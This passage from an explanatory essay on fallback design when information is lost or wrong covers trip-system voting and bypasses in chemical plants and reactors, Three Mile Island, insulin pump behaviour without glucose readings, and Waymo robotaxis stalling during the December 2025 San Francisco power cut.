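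Mondal warns against using these formulas for real designs. Their biggest omission is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several sensors at once. The fuller formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) include it, along with repair time. If 10% of dangerous failures affect every sensor, the figure for two-out-of-three rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0013 under Lundteigen and Rausand's formula, and shared faults account for three-quarters of the new figure. One-out-of-two rises to about 0.0011, so it loses most of its advantage over two-out-of-three.

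Adding identical sensors therefore achieves less than the simple formulas suggest. Mondal's *Effect of redundancy/voting in SIL calculation* recommends connecting the sensors to the process at separate points and running their cables through separate junction boxes. Engineers can also measure the same quantity with different technologies, but maintenance crews then have to learn several calibration and repair procedures and stock more kinds of spare parts.

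Spurious trips matter for safety as well as production. Ye (2020) points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable spurious trip rate, although many safety engineers overlook this. As in aircraft, people may switch off a protection that often acts needlessly. Frequent trips also give them more chances to make mistakes during restarts. Some spurious trips are hazardous in themselves. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* of a valve that closes without warning on the outlet of a vessel separating oil, gas and water.

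### When one of three sensors fails

Suppose the logic solver detects that one of three sensors has failed. If it counts that sensor as a vote to trip, one more vote from either working sensor will shut the plant down. This one-out-of-two protection has a 0.00013 chance of failing on demand and causes 0.02 spurious trips a year. If the logic solver ignores the failed sensor but still requires two votes, both working sensors must vote to trip. This two-out-of-two protection causes 0.0001 spurious trips a year, but its chance of failing on demand is 0.02, about 150 times higher.

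The earlier cost rule applies here too. If the plant needs to trip once every ten years, then while the fault lasts, ignoring the failed sensor leads to 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 missed trips a year, and counting it as a vote to trip leads to 0.02 spurious trips a year. Counting it therefore costs less if a missed trip costs more than about ten times as much as a spurious one. Many plants should meet this condition easily, because a missed trip could mean an explosion.

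If the designer doesn't make this choice, the plant will still get one of the two results. A pressure sensor that fails and reads zero counts as a vote to trip if the system guards against low pressure, and as a vote against tripping if it guards against high pressure. In the second case, the logic solver treats the zero as a safe pressure, so the plant has two-out-of-two protection without anybody knowing. Engineers can prevent this with a "live zero", in which even the lowest valid reading produces a small current, so no current means that the sensor or its wiring has failed.

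The IEC required designers to specify what the software does when a reading is out of range or a circuit is open or shorted. Engineers also had to test the response to invalid readings before the plant started up. On the Cambrian railway lines, a similar test with the list of speed limits not loaded might have revealed the fault before trains ran without those limits.

A sensor that gives a wrong but plausible reading is harder to catch. With three sensors, the logic solver can compare each one with the middle value. In an example in *What Is Real RRF for 3 Sensors w Mid Value Select* (2021), an alarm sounds if a sensor differs from the middle value by more than 5% for more than five minutes, and technicians then have 72 hours to repair the sensor. Unlike comparing the two sensors on the redesigned 737 MAX, comparing three usually identifies the faulty one. But if two drift together, the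 logic solver may flag the good one as faulty.

Ignoring a failed sensor is much less risky when there are four. If any two of the four can trip the plant and the logic solver ignores one, the remaining three still provide two-out-of-three protection.

### How long a plant may run with a fault

IEC let plants keep running with some dangerous faults, depending on how much protection was left. If the equipment could tolerate a single fault, the plant could either run safely during the repair or go to a safe state. It had to go to the safe state if the repair took longer than engineers had assumed when they calculated the chance of failure. The current edition, IEC (2017), still has a section on how systems must behave when they detect a fault.

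The time limit on ignoring a failed sensor makes a large difference. If a two-out-of-three system loses one sensor each year and ignores it for 72 hours, its average chance of failing on demand rises from 0.0004 to about 0.00056. If the repair takes six months, the average rises to about 0.01, which gives the plant the same protection as a single sensor.

If the protection depended entirely on the failed equipment, the plant could run during the repair only with temporary measures that reduced the risk at least as much as the working trip system had. If the protection also had to act continuously, rather than only in an occasional emergency, IEC did not allow the plant to keep running during the repair. The system had to detect the fault and reach a safe state before an accident could develop.

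Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a longtime contributor to the US committee on these standards, says in a company podcast that nearly everyone assumes a 72-hour repair. That suits a plant with spare parts on site and technicians nearby, but an offshore platform or a site in northern Alaska may need longer. The assumed time should reflect how long a repair would actually take.

Marszal also describes a case in which tripping and carrying on both have serious drawbacks. An oil refinery burns waste hydrogen sulphide in a reactor to recover the sulphur, and some refineries add pure oxygen to the air to process more of it. Too much oxygen can set the catalyst on fire, so the reactor trips if a temperature sensor reads too high. If that sensor fails, a trip might force the whole refinery to shut down, while carrying on risks destroying the catalyst. Marszal suggests shutting off only the pure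 oxygen and running the reactor on air until technicians replace the sensor. The refinery then processes a little less, but a fire is much less likely.

### How reactors treat a failed channel

US reactor rules often require operators to count a failed channel (a sensor with its wiring and electronics) as a vote to trip. The rules for one reactor, in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), require operators to put a failed channel in the tripped condition unless this would shut down the reactor immediately. They also allow technicians to test a channel for a few hours without tripping it, as long as a working channel in the same trip system is monitoring the same quantity.

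NRC's *Issue 112* describes a proposal to relax such rules at Westinghouse reactors. Operators would have six hours instead of one before they had to trip a failed channel. They could also bypass it for four hours instead of two while technicians tested another channel. The changes would make core damage from a failure to trip the reactor more likely and core damage following a false trip less likely.

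A reactor's safety calculation therefore includes the risk of a false trip as well as the risk of not tripping. A sudden shutdown relies on pumps and valves to remove the heat that the core keeps producing, and any of them may fail. An hour may also be too short for technicians to diagnose a fault properly, so a somewhat longer limit is reasonable if other channels are working.

### Who may bypass the protection

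A bypass disables part of a trip system, usually so that technicians can test or repair it while the plant runs. Bypassing a whole protection for 72 hours a year leaves the plant without it 0.8% of the time. That is about 20 times the 0.0004 chance of failure for two-out-of-three voting, so careless bypassing can cancel the benefit of the extra sensors.

Lundteigen and Rausand give a similar example for a one-out-of-two system with more reliable components. Hidden faults contribute 0.000026 to the system's chance of failure. If technicians disconnect both components for a month whenever they repair one, the repairs add 0.0015, nearly 60 times as much. The repairs add far less if technicians isolate only the broken component.

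IEC told designers to minimise the need for bypasses while the plant is running and to protect bypass switches with keys or passwords. An alarm or an operating procedure had to alert the operator to any bypass. Written procedures had to set out the extra precautions to take while the protection was off, and operators had to learn when they could use each switch. Alarms and manual shutdown controls were supposed to keep working during a bypass, so an operator could still stop the plant.

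These rules make it harder to bypass the protection than to shut down the plant. This is sensible for equipment with a safe state, because a mistaken shutdown usually costs money, while a mistaken bypass can leave people unprotected for days. It works less well for emergency cooling, which has to keep running after the reactor has shut down.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The pressure rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to BTW Media, cooling water escaped for about two hours and 22 minutes before operators closed a second valve behind it.

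The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) found that a light in the control room had misled the operators. The light showed that the control system had sent the signal to close a valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve was closed. The light worked as designed, so testing it for faults would not have helped. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, concludes in a summary that a "command to close" signal is "not an adequate proxy" for the valve's position.

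The operators had evidence that contradicted the light. The pipe downstream of the valve was unusually hot, water was collecting in the containment building, and the pressure in the cooling system was falling. But more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. Under those conditions, people were likely to rely on a clear signal that appeared to show the valve's position.

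Westinghouse reactors use two measurements to avoid the same mistake with control rods. According to NRC (2004), one system counts the pulses sent to move the rods. It is accurate to within one step, but it counts a pulse even if the rod doesn't move. A second system uses coils to sense the rod's actual position, normally to within six steps. Operators must check that the two agree to within 12 steps. The second system is less precise, but it is the only one that can reveal a stuck rod. If more than one of its position indicators in a group fails, operators must immediately put the rods under manual control. They then have 24 hours to restore the indicators before they must start shutting down the reactor.

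At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, as they should have. The operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and were afraid of filling the system completely. A valve at the top of that tank was stuck open, so the level there could stay high while the core was losing water. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve open.

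It is hard to put most of the blame on the operators. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling because the pressurizer level was rising. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could damage the fuel. Neither the company nor the NRC told other plants what operators should do. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The Kemeny Commission listed improper actions by the crew but also found their training deficient.

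At Three Mile Island, cutting back the pumps had much the same effect as bypassing a protection, but the operators saw it as ordinary control of the water level. A ban on adjusting the pumps would have prevented the core damage, but it would also have stopped operators from preventing overfilling when that was the real danger. A better rule would let them reduce the flow only when separate pressure and temperature readings showed that the water in the reactor was well below boiling. If either reading were missing, the pumps would keep running. Under this rule, the falling pressure during the accident would probably have ruled out the reduction.

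According to IChemE, a backup system was also unavailable during the accident because nobody had correctly reset an isolation valve after a test a few days earlier. The NRC's later review plan for reactor trip systems lists ["Bypass and Inoperable Status Indication"] among the requirements that followed the accident. Such a display can show operators which protections are missing, but it has to detect the valve's actual position, or it could mislead them as the relief valve light did.

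## What insulin pumps do when glucose readings stop

An insulin pump cannot safely shut down and wait for a repair as a chemical plant can, because people with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin of their own. Insulin lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Without it, the body burns fat instead and produces acids called ketones, which can build up and cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a condition that can be fatal. Too much insulin is also dangerous because it can lower blood glucose so far that the person has a seizure, loses consciousness or dies within hours.

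An insulin pump that loses its glucose readings has no safe state, because any amount of insulin it delivers, including none, could be wrong. Manufacturers have chosen different amounts, and one system eventually stops delivering insulin.

### How automated insulin delivery works

An automated system combines a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and a pump. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin and sends readings by radio, often every five minutes. The algorithm uses these readings to adjust the dose. The pump delivers a steady background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, to cover meals or correct high glucose.

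In July 2026 the Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists published a comparison of five systems, all of which require the user to report meals (ADCES, 2026). Four require the carbohydrate content in grams. With the fifth, the iLet, the user reports only whether the meal is usual for them, larger or smaller.

A wrong glucose reading can lead directly to a dangerous dose of insulin. Suppose one unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) and the target is 100. The dose for a reading of 250 is three units, to lower glucose by 150. That dose could kill the person if their true level was already 100.

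Correct readings also go out of date quickly. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* describes an alarm for glucose below 100 mg/dL and falling by at least 2 mg/dL a minute. At that rate, a level of 110 would reach 70, the bottom of the usual target range, in 20 minutes. Ten minutes later it would be 50, low enough to need urgent treatment.

### What each system delivers without readings

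Sensors and pumps often lose contact briefly in normal use, so three of the five systems wait 15 or 20 minutes before changing how they work. The table draws on the ADCES comparison and the manufacturers' instructions.

| System | Insulin delivered without readings | Time limit | How full automation returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | The lower of a programmed and a learned basal rate | None | Readings return |
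| MiniMed 780G | A basal rate based on past delivery | About four hours, then the programmed basal rate | Readings return; after the time limit, the user must also enter a fingerstick value |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | The programmed basal rate | None | Readings return |
| twiist | The programmed basal rate | None | Readings return |
| iLet | A learned basal rate, with corrections based on fingerstick values | 72 hours (48 in the first week), then no insulin | Readings return |

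The Omnipod 5 has the most cautious basal rule. According to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025), it enters a state called "Automated: Limited" after 20 minutes without readings. Every five minutes it then compares the basal rate the user programmed for that time of day with a rate it has calculated from recent insulin use, and delivers the lower one.

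Choosing the lower rate makes sense because a moderate excess of insulin usually becomes dangerous sooner than a moderate shortage. This choice protects new users less, since the system has no history for them and estimates its first "learned" rate from the programmed one. It also gives too little insulin to someone who is ill and temporarily needs more. Neither rate adjusts if glucose starts to fall.

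A programmed rate may be out of date. Tandem's t:slim X2 and Mobi adjust the programmed rate up and down all day, so users have a good chance of noticing a badly chosen rate in ordinary use. The Omnipod 5 and MiniMed 780G instead calculate their automated basal doses from the user's total daily insulin, so a user could go months without noticing that the programmed rate no longer suits them. A MiniMed user might first find out when the pump switches to that rate after four hours without readings.

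Stopping insulin is also a dosing decision, and it needs a time limit. If the Omnipod 5 has already paused insulin for low glucose when the readings stop, it keeps insulin off until the pause has lasted an hour in total, then resumes at the lower basal rate. The iLet stops insulin for an hour if the user enters a low fingerstick value, then restarts it unless the user enters another low value.

Automatic restarting has a serious drawback, because a person who is unconscious from low glucose cannot enter another value to keep the insulin off. But a pump that waited indefinitely for input could cause ketoacidosis in someone who had recovered and fallen asleep. Waiting an hour is a reasonable compromise when the pump resumes only a basal dose.

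### When the iLet stops altogether

The iLet has no manual mode and no basal rate for the user to program. It starts from the user's weight and learns how much insulin they need. When the sensor goes offline, the iLet delivers the basal dose it has learned and treats each fingerstick value as if it had come from the sensor. It gives a correction dose if the value is high, and the user can still announce meals.

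When the user enters fingerstick readings in place of the sensor's, more of the automation keeps working than with a fixed basal rate, but the user has to test often. Beta Bionics' *Patient Success Worksheet* says that users must enter a value every hour during their first week with the iLet, and every four hours after that. The pump can run this way for up to 48 hours in the first week, which would take about 48 fingersticks, including those at night. The limit later rises to 72 hours, which would take about 18. Testing early does not cancel the next scheduled alert, so a user who tests just before going to bed may still have to wake up and test again.

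If the user goes too long without entering a fingerstick value, the iLet stops all insulin. Entering a new value restarts it, but only until the overall time limit expires. After that, the iLet needs a sensor reading, and the user must switch to another treatment, such as injections. A countdown on the screen warns them in advance.

The time limit discourages people from relying on a mode that controls glucose less well, and makes them less likely to inject insulin while the pump is still delivering it. But stopping all insulin delivery is hard to justify for a user who has entered every value on time, because the learned basal dose is still no more dangerous than no insulin at the 73rd hour. A safer design would continue a reduced basal dose until the user confirmed that they had started injections, although a user who never answered could then have low glucose without any check on it.

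### Alarms and time in automated mode

The Omnipod 5 displays "Limited" after 20 minutes without readings but sounds its missing-readings alarm only after an hour. The alarm repeats every 15 minutes until the user acknowledges it, and a new one follows every hour until readings return. During an eight-hour gap overnight, a user who acknowledged each alarm promptly would hear at least seven. The iLet alerts the user after 30 minutes without readings and separately prompts the user for fingerstick values.

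Tired users may ignore frequent alarms, but a silent fallback would leave a sleeping user unaware that the pump had stopped adjusting insulin to their glucose. The Omnipod 5 waits an hour before sounding an alarm, which avoids alarms for short gaps and limits the time without a warning. This is a sensible balance if the user's glucose was steady when the readings stopped, but less so if it was falling fast. An algorithm that used the last trend could sound the alarm earlier when glucose was falling fast.

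Users can lose a considerable benefit during a gap in readings. Insulet reports a trial in which 240 people with type 1 diabetes used the Omnipod 5 for three months after two weeks on their usual treatment. With the system, the share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children, a gain of about 3.7 hours a day, and from 64.7% to 73.9% in adolescents and adults, a gain of about 2.2 hours a day. Insulet acknowledges that the trial may overestimate the improvement because it had no control group.

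The share of time spent in automated mode, a common measure of these systems, can mislead. If a sensor sends no readings for three hours, an Omnipod 5 user remains in automated mode throughout, because "Limited" counts as part of that mode. A t:slim user leaves automated mode after 20 minutes, which takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, or 11% of the day, off their total. Yet neither pump could adjust insulin to glucose for most of that gap. A fairer measure would count only the time when the pump was using current readings to adjust the dose.

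A pump may also leave automated mode for reasons unrelated to lost readings. Medtronic's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* lists the reasons for SmartGuard, the MiniMed 780G's automated mode. The user may have switched off SmartGuard or the sensor, disconnected the transmitter, or suspended all insulin for four hours. SmartGuard may also stop after the pump has spent four hours delivering basal insulin based on past doses, a fallback it can use even while readings are arriving. According to ADCES, the pump uses this fallback when it detects that the sensor may be inaccurate or when it has been delivering its maximum or minimum dose for too long.

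### What US regulators require

In December 2019, after Tandem applied for approval of its Control-IQ algorithm, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a regulatory category for dosing algorithms that can work with separately approved sensors and pumps. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the conditions, called "special controls", that every algorithm in the category must meet.

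Manufacturers must show that the system maintains "safe therapy" when communication fails and when it returns. They must also test how the system handles events during the outage, such as a blocked pump. The algorithm must continue to operate safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds. It must also record its commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections so investigators can reconstruct what happened.

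These rules do not specify how many minutes a system may wait or how much insulin is safe without readings. This flexibility is useful because the right fallback depends on what information the algorithm has and what the user can do, and it explains how systems can have such different fallbacks. The FDA cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm under this regulation on December 3, 2025 (FDA, 2025).

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives more detailed, non-binding advice. It covers any device that measures something in the body and automatically adjusts treatment, including insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines.

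FDA advises manufacturers to plan how the algorithm responds to missing data and poor signals. Its example is a device that loses its sensor and continues to deliver a drug at a preset level while notifying the user. If the fallback relies on a person, the manufacturer should consider how long that person takes to react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. It should then test whether users can do the task. The fallback must not interfere with anyone trying to take over.

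The person also needs enough information to avoid an unprepared handover like the one the Air France 447 pilots faced. FDA recommends showing how much of the drug the device has delivered, how the patient's condition has changed, why the mode switched and how to fix the problem. The iLet meets part of this need by displaying the user's daily insulin totals, which can help them and their doctor work out doses for injections. But a person who has left every dose to the iLet may be out of practice at judging doses, a problem FDA calls skill degradation.

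Returning to automation can be dangerous too. Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G System User Guide* warns that the pump does not count insulin the user has injected by syringe or pen. If the user injects three units during a sensor failure and the algorithm then resumes, it may give more insulin for the same high glucose. FDA recommends that, before resuming, a device ask about treatment given during the gap. The t:slim and twiist resume automatically, which is convenient, and they can count the boluses they delivered themselves, but the user has to remember the danger from injections.

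### Readings that were wrong but not missing

In November 2025 the sensor manufacturer Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors after it found in internal testing that some could give falsely low glucose readings. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* put the number affected at about 3 million.

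By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. FDA classified the recall as its most serious type and warned that people who trusted the readings might eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. In the notice, FDA does not say whether any of those harmed used automated delivery, so these figures cannot show how often a pump made the error worse. However, the Libre 3 Plus works with four of the five systems in the table, all except the MiniMed 780G.

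A rule for missing data cannot catch a sensor that keeps sending wrong readings. Suppose a person's glucose is 220 mg/dL and the sensor sends a reading of 65 every five minutes. Each reading is recent, correctly formatted and physically possible, so it resets the timer that would otherwise start the fallback. Pausing insulin would be reasonable if the person's glucose were 65, but at 220 the person needs more.

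If a glucose sensor gives false low readings, losing the readings would be safer than continuing to receive them. Without readings, the Omnipod 5 would resume basal insulin after a pause of at most an hour, but false low readings could keep the insulin paused for longer.

If Insulet's Omnipod 5 has paused insulin for too long and glucose has barely changed, a "Check blood glucose" alarm prompts the user to do a fingerstick test. Newer versions also switch to "Limited" so basal insulin can resume, and stay there until the user acknowledges the alarm. This check can detect a mismatch between the dose and its expected effect, which a timer cannot do.

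A check that relies on long pauses will still miss some errors. A sensor that shows 110 when the true level is 200 may never cause a long pause, because 110 looks close to the target. The user would have to notice symptoms or compare the sensor with a fingerstick. Adding a second sensor could reveal a disagreement between the two automatically, as on the redesigned 737 MAX, but the user would have to wear and pay for both.

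The opposite error calls for an even faster response. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* describes other Libre 3 sensors that could read too high, with a risk of severe low glucose. An algorithm that acts on such readings may keep adding insulin. The Omnipod 5 sounds an alarm if it has delivered its maximum dose for too long, but ADCES lists only a prolonged pause as a reason for the alarm to trigger "Limited". Reducing the dose automatically would protect someone whose sensor reads too high, but it would harm someone whose glucose really is high, perhaps because the pump is leaking. A fingerstick test can distinguish the two cases if the user is awake to do it.

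## Driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A driverless car that lacks information can usually stop, but it may stop where it causes new problems. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some robotaxis run by Waymo waited at junctions for a remote worker to confirm that they could cross. The workers fell behind, and the stationary cars added to the congestion. During the outage, Waymo cars also blocked buses, fire engines and an ambulance.

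### Why the cars waited

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid rides in driverless cars. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns to cross. In some cases the software also asks the company's remote assistance team to confirm that crossing is safe, and the car waits until somebody answers.

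A car that must wait for confirmation before proceeding fails closed. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the power cut, that it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, and answers usually came quickly, so each check caused little delay.

The first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars crossed the affected intersections without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above usual and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

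Suspending the service stopped new rides but left the cars on the streets. A car returning to its depot might have to pass several more dark signals and could send a new request at each one. The city received most of its reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

### Waymo's figures and the city's

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, workers had to retrieve it. Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

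Dividing the 1,593 stops by 7,000 would not give a failure rate for dark signals. Waymo points out that the stops include cars held up by congestion or other people's erratic driving, and that nobody can be sure whether a car needed help without reviewing the stop. One car could also stop several times, which the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) overlooked when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

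The 96% figure is also only partly reassuring, because it does not distinguish a car that moved after three minutes from one that moved after forty. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

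The fire department recorded three cases in which a Waymo car interfered with its work:

- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled car on its way. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and were still asking when help would arrive at 5:55. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.
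- At about 5:40 p.m., a car blocked a street that a second fire crew needed to reach a working fire. A dispatcher who called Waymo at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes, but even that is a long time for a dispatcher on a day when 911 calls were about 40% above average.

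Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four. The city admits that its records are incomplete and that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Still, its evidence shows that the cars delayed emergency services. The car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before requests surged, so a shortage of remote workers cannot explain every incident.

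Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that its rulemaking should address. That claim is hard to accept, partly because the hotline had failed before. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times on June 8, 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

### Who could move a car

Passengers could leave a stopped car but could not drive it. Waymo advises them to stay seated with their seatbelts on, although they may get out if they think they should. They can also speak to the company's support staff through the screen or the app.

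Firefighters had more authority, but using it took time. They first try to direct a car with hand signals. If this fails, they contact Waymo through the car's external speaker and microphone. If Waymo's staff cannot move the car remotely, the staff may release control so a firefighter can drive it away. The last two steps depend on Waymo staff answering. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in requests had delayed answers to the first responder hotline as well as to the cars.

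### How the queue grows

As an example with invented numbers, suppose remote reviewers can clear 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so after 20 minutes 600 requests are waiting. If reviewers answer them in order, a new request waits 600/60 = 10 minutes.

If arrivals fall to 40 a minute after the 20-minute surge, reviewers can reduce the queue by only 20 a minute and need another 30 minutes to clear it, so the delays last 50 minutes in total.

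This example assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many cars are waiting. In a fixed fleet, the rate would fall because a car waiting at one junction cannot send a request about the next. Suppose 800 cars would send 90 requests a minute with all of them moving. Once about 267 are waiting, the other 533 send only 60 a minute, which the reviewers can handle. The queue stops growing and each request waits about four and a half minutes, but a third of the fleet is standing still.

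Waiting cars may also create new requests by blocking other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that photographs from that Saturday showed robotaxis in each other's way. He suggests that a company may have to free particular cars first, and that handling the queue poorly could cause longer delays than the shortage of reviewers alone would.

Answering requests in the order they arrive is therefore a poor rule. If five of every 90 requests come from cars blocking an ambulance or fire engine, reviewers can respond to those five almost at once and still answer 55 others each minute. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a triage system for operational problems.

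Staffing for an average day is also risky because a power cut affects all the cars at once. If each of the 800 cars normally asks for help once every 40 minutes, they send 20 requests a minute, a third of what the reviewers can handle. If each car asks every nine minutes during a power cut, they send about 89 requests a minute, which exceeds the reviewers' capacity. A chemical plant has the same weakness when a shared fault can disable several sensors. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many cars it had for each remote worker, so the city cannot judge how much spare capacity the company has.

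Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). Backup staff would help with a moderate surge in questions from the cars, but reducing the number of questions is cheaper than paying the very large reserve needed to cover every car in a city-wide emergency.

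A longer queue can also make a check not worth the wait. Suppose a ten-second wait costs 1 unit and a collision costs 10,000. By the cost rule for blocking an action, waiting is worthwhile if the chance that crossing is unsafe exceeds about 0.01%. If the wait grows to ten minutes and its cost rises to 60, the threshold becomes about 0.6%. Many checks that were worth making at 4 p.m. might therefore not be worth making at 6 p.m., even though the danger at the junction is the same.

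The software therefore needs a rule for unanswered requests, and that rule should not treat silence as consent. After 30 seconds, for example, the car itself could run a stricter check and cross only if it had a clear view of every approach. A car that failed this check could turn away from the junction or park, if it had room. Some cars would still be stuck, but far fewer cars would depend on the queue of requests.

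### Surge alerts and the blackout flag

Waymo told the CPUC about two fixes. The first is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example with 90 requests a minute, the wait reaches one minute after two minutes, so an alert at that point would come 18 minutes before the wait reached ten minutes. The alert would not clear any requests itself, so staff would have to use that time to call in more reviewers, stop new rides or keep cars out of the area.

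The second fix lets Waymo flag a region as having a blackout. Cars there receive the flag and send fewer requests about dark signals. If this cut requests from 90 to 50 a minute, no queue would form.

Trusting the flag makes good statistical sense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software mistakes a working signal for a dark one on 1 in 100,000 approaches, perhaps because of glare. On an ordinary day, 1 signal in 10,000 really is dark. The software would then report about 11 dark signals in 100,000 approaches, and one of them would be working. Asking a person is sensible then, because there is a 9% chance that cross traffic has a green light and will not stop. In a blackout that has disabled 90% of signals, fewer than 1 in 800,000 of the reported dark signals would be working, so there is little reason to ask.

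The car's safety therefore now depends on the flag. If power returns and the flag stays on, the chance of a mistake goes back to 9%, but the cars no longer ask for confirmation. The same problem occurs at the edge of the blackout if the marked region is too large. A missing flag is less dangerous because the cars go back to asking, although the queue may also return.

A sensible design would make the flag expire after a few minutes unless renewed, and would cancel it for any street where several cars had detected working lights. Waymo does not explain in its filing how it sets or removes the flag, or whether the flag expires.

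The flag and remote assistance also both need a communication link. Smith points out that if a power cut took down all wireless service, the cars could not receive remote help. They could not receive a new flag either. Waymo's cars evidently had a link for most of December 20, so the power cut that day did not test this more serious failure.

### Why pulling over can be worse

A "minimal risk condition" is the stable state that an automated car should reach when it cannot complete its trip. The term comes from J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A Level 3 system relies on a person to take over on request, while a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

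Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts. Smith argues that Level 3 may be the more accurate label for a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. If cars need remote workers to get them out of dangerous positions, the number of available workers limits how many cars can operate safely. Some proposals for AI agents make this condition explicit.

Requiring a driverless car to leave the traffic lane whenever it can is dangerous, as a collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, showed. A human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but it hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled towards the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

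The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the collision for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified it as a side impact. After a side impact, the software was designed to move the car out of traffic. It did not recognise that the woman was under the car. Leaving the lane is reasonable after a minor scrape if there is evidence that nobody is in the way, but the software moved the car without that evidence.

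Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to such collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cyprus Mail reports that Cruise eventually stopped operating.

The fallback has to depend on what has just happened. A car waiting at a dark junction should usually get out of the way, but one that has hit something it cannot identify should stay where it is until a person has checked around and under it. If the software cannot determine whether the car has hit a person, the fallback should be the same as if it had. This will sometimes block a street for no reason, but moving the car can kill someone.

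### Takeover requests in the UN rules

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a person in the driver's seat gets the first chance to respond. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Since January 2023, amendments have allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. The United States does not use the UN approval system, so the regulation does not apply to Waymo's cars in California.

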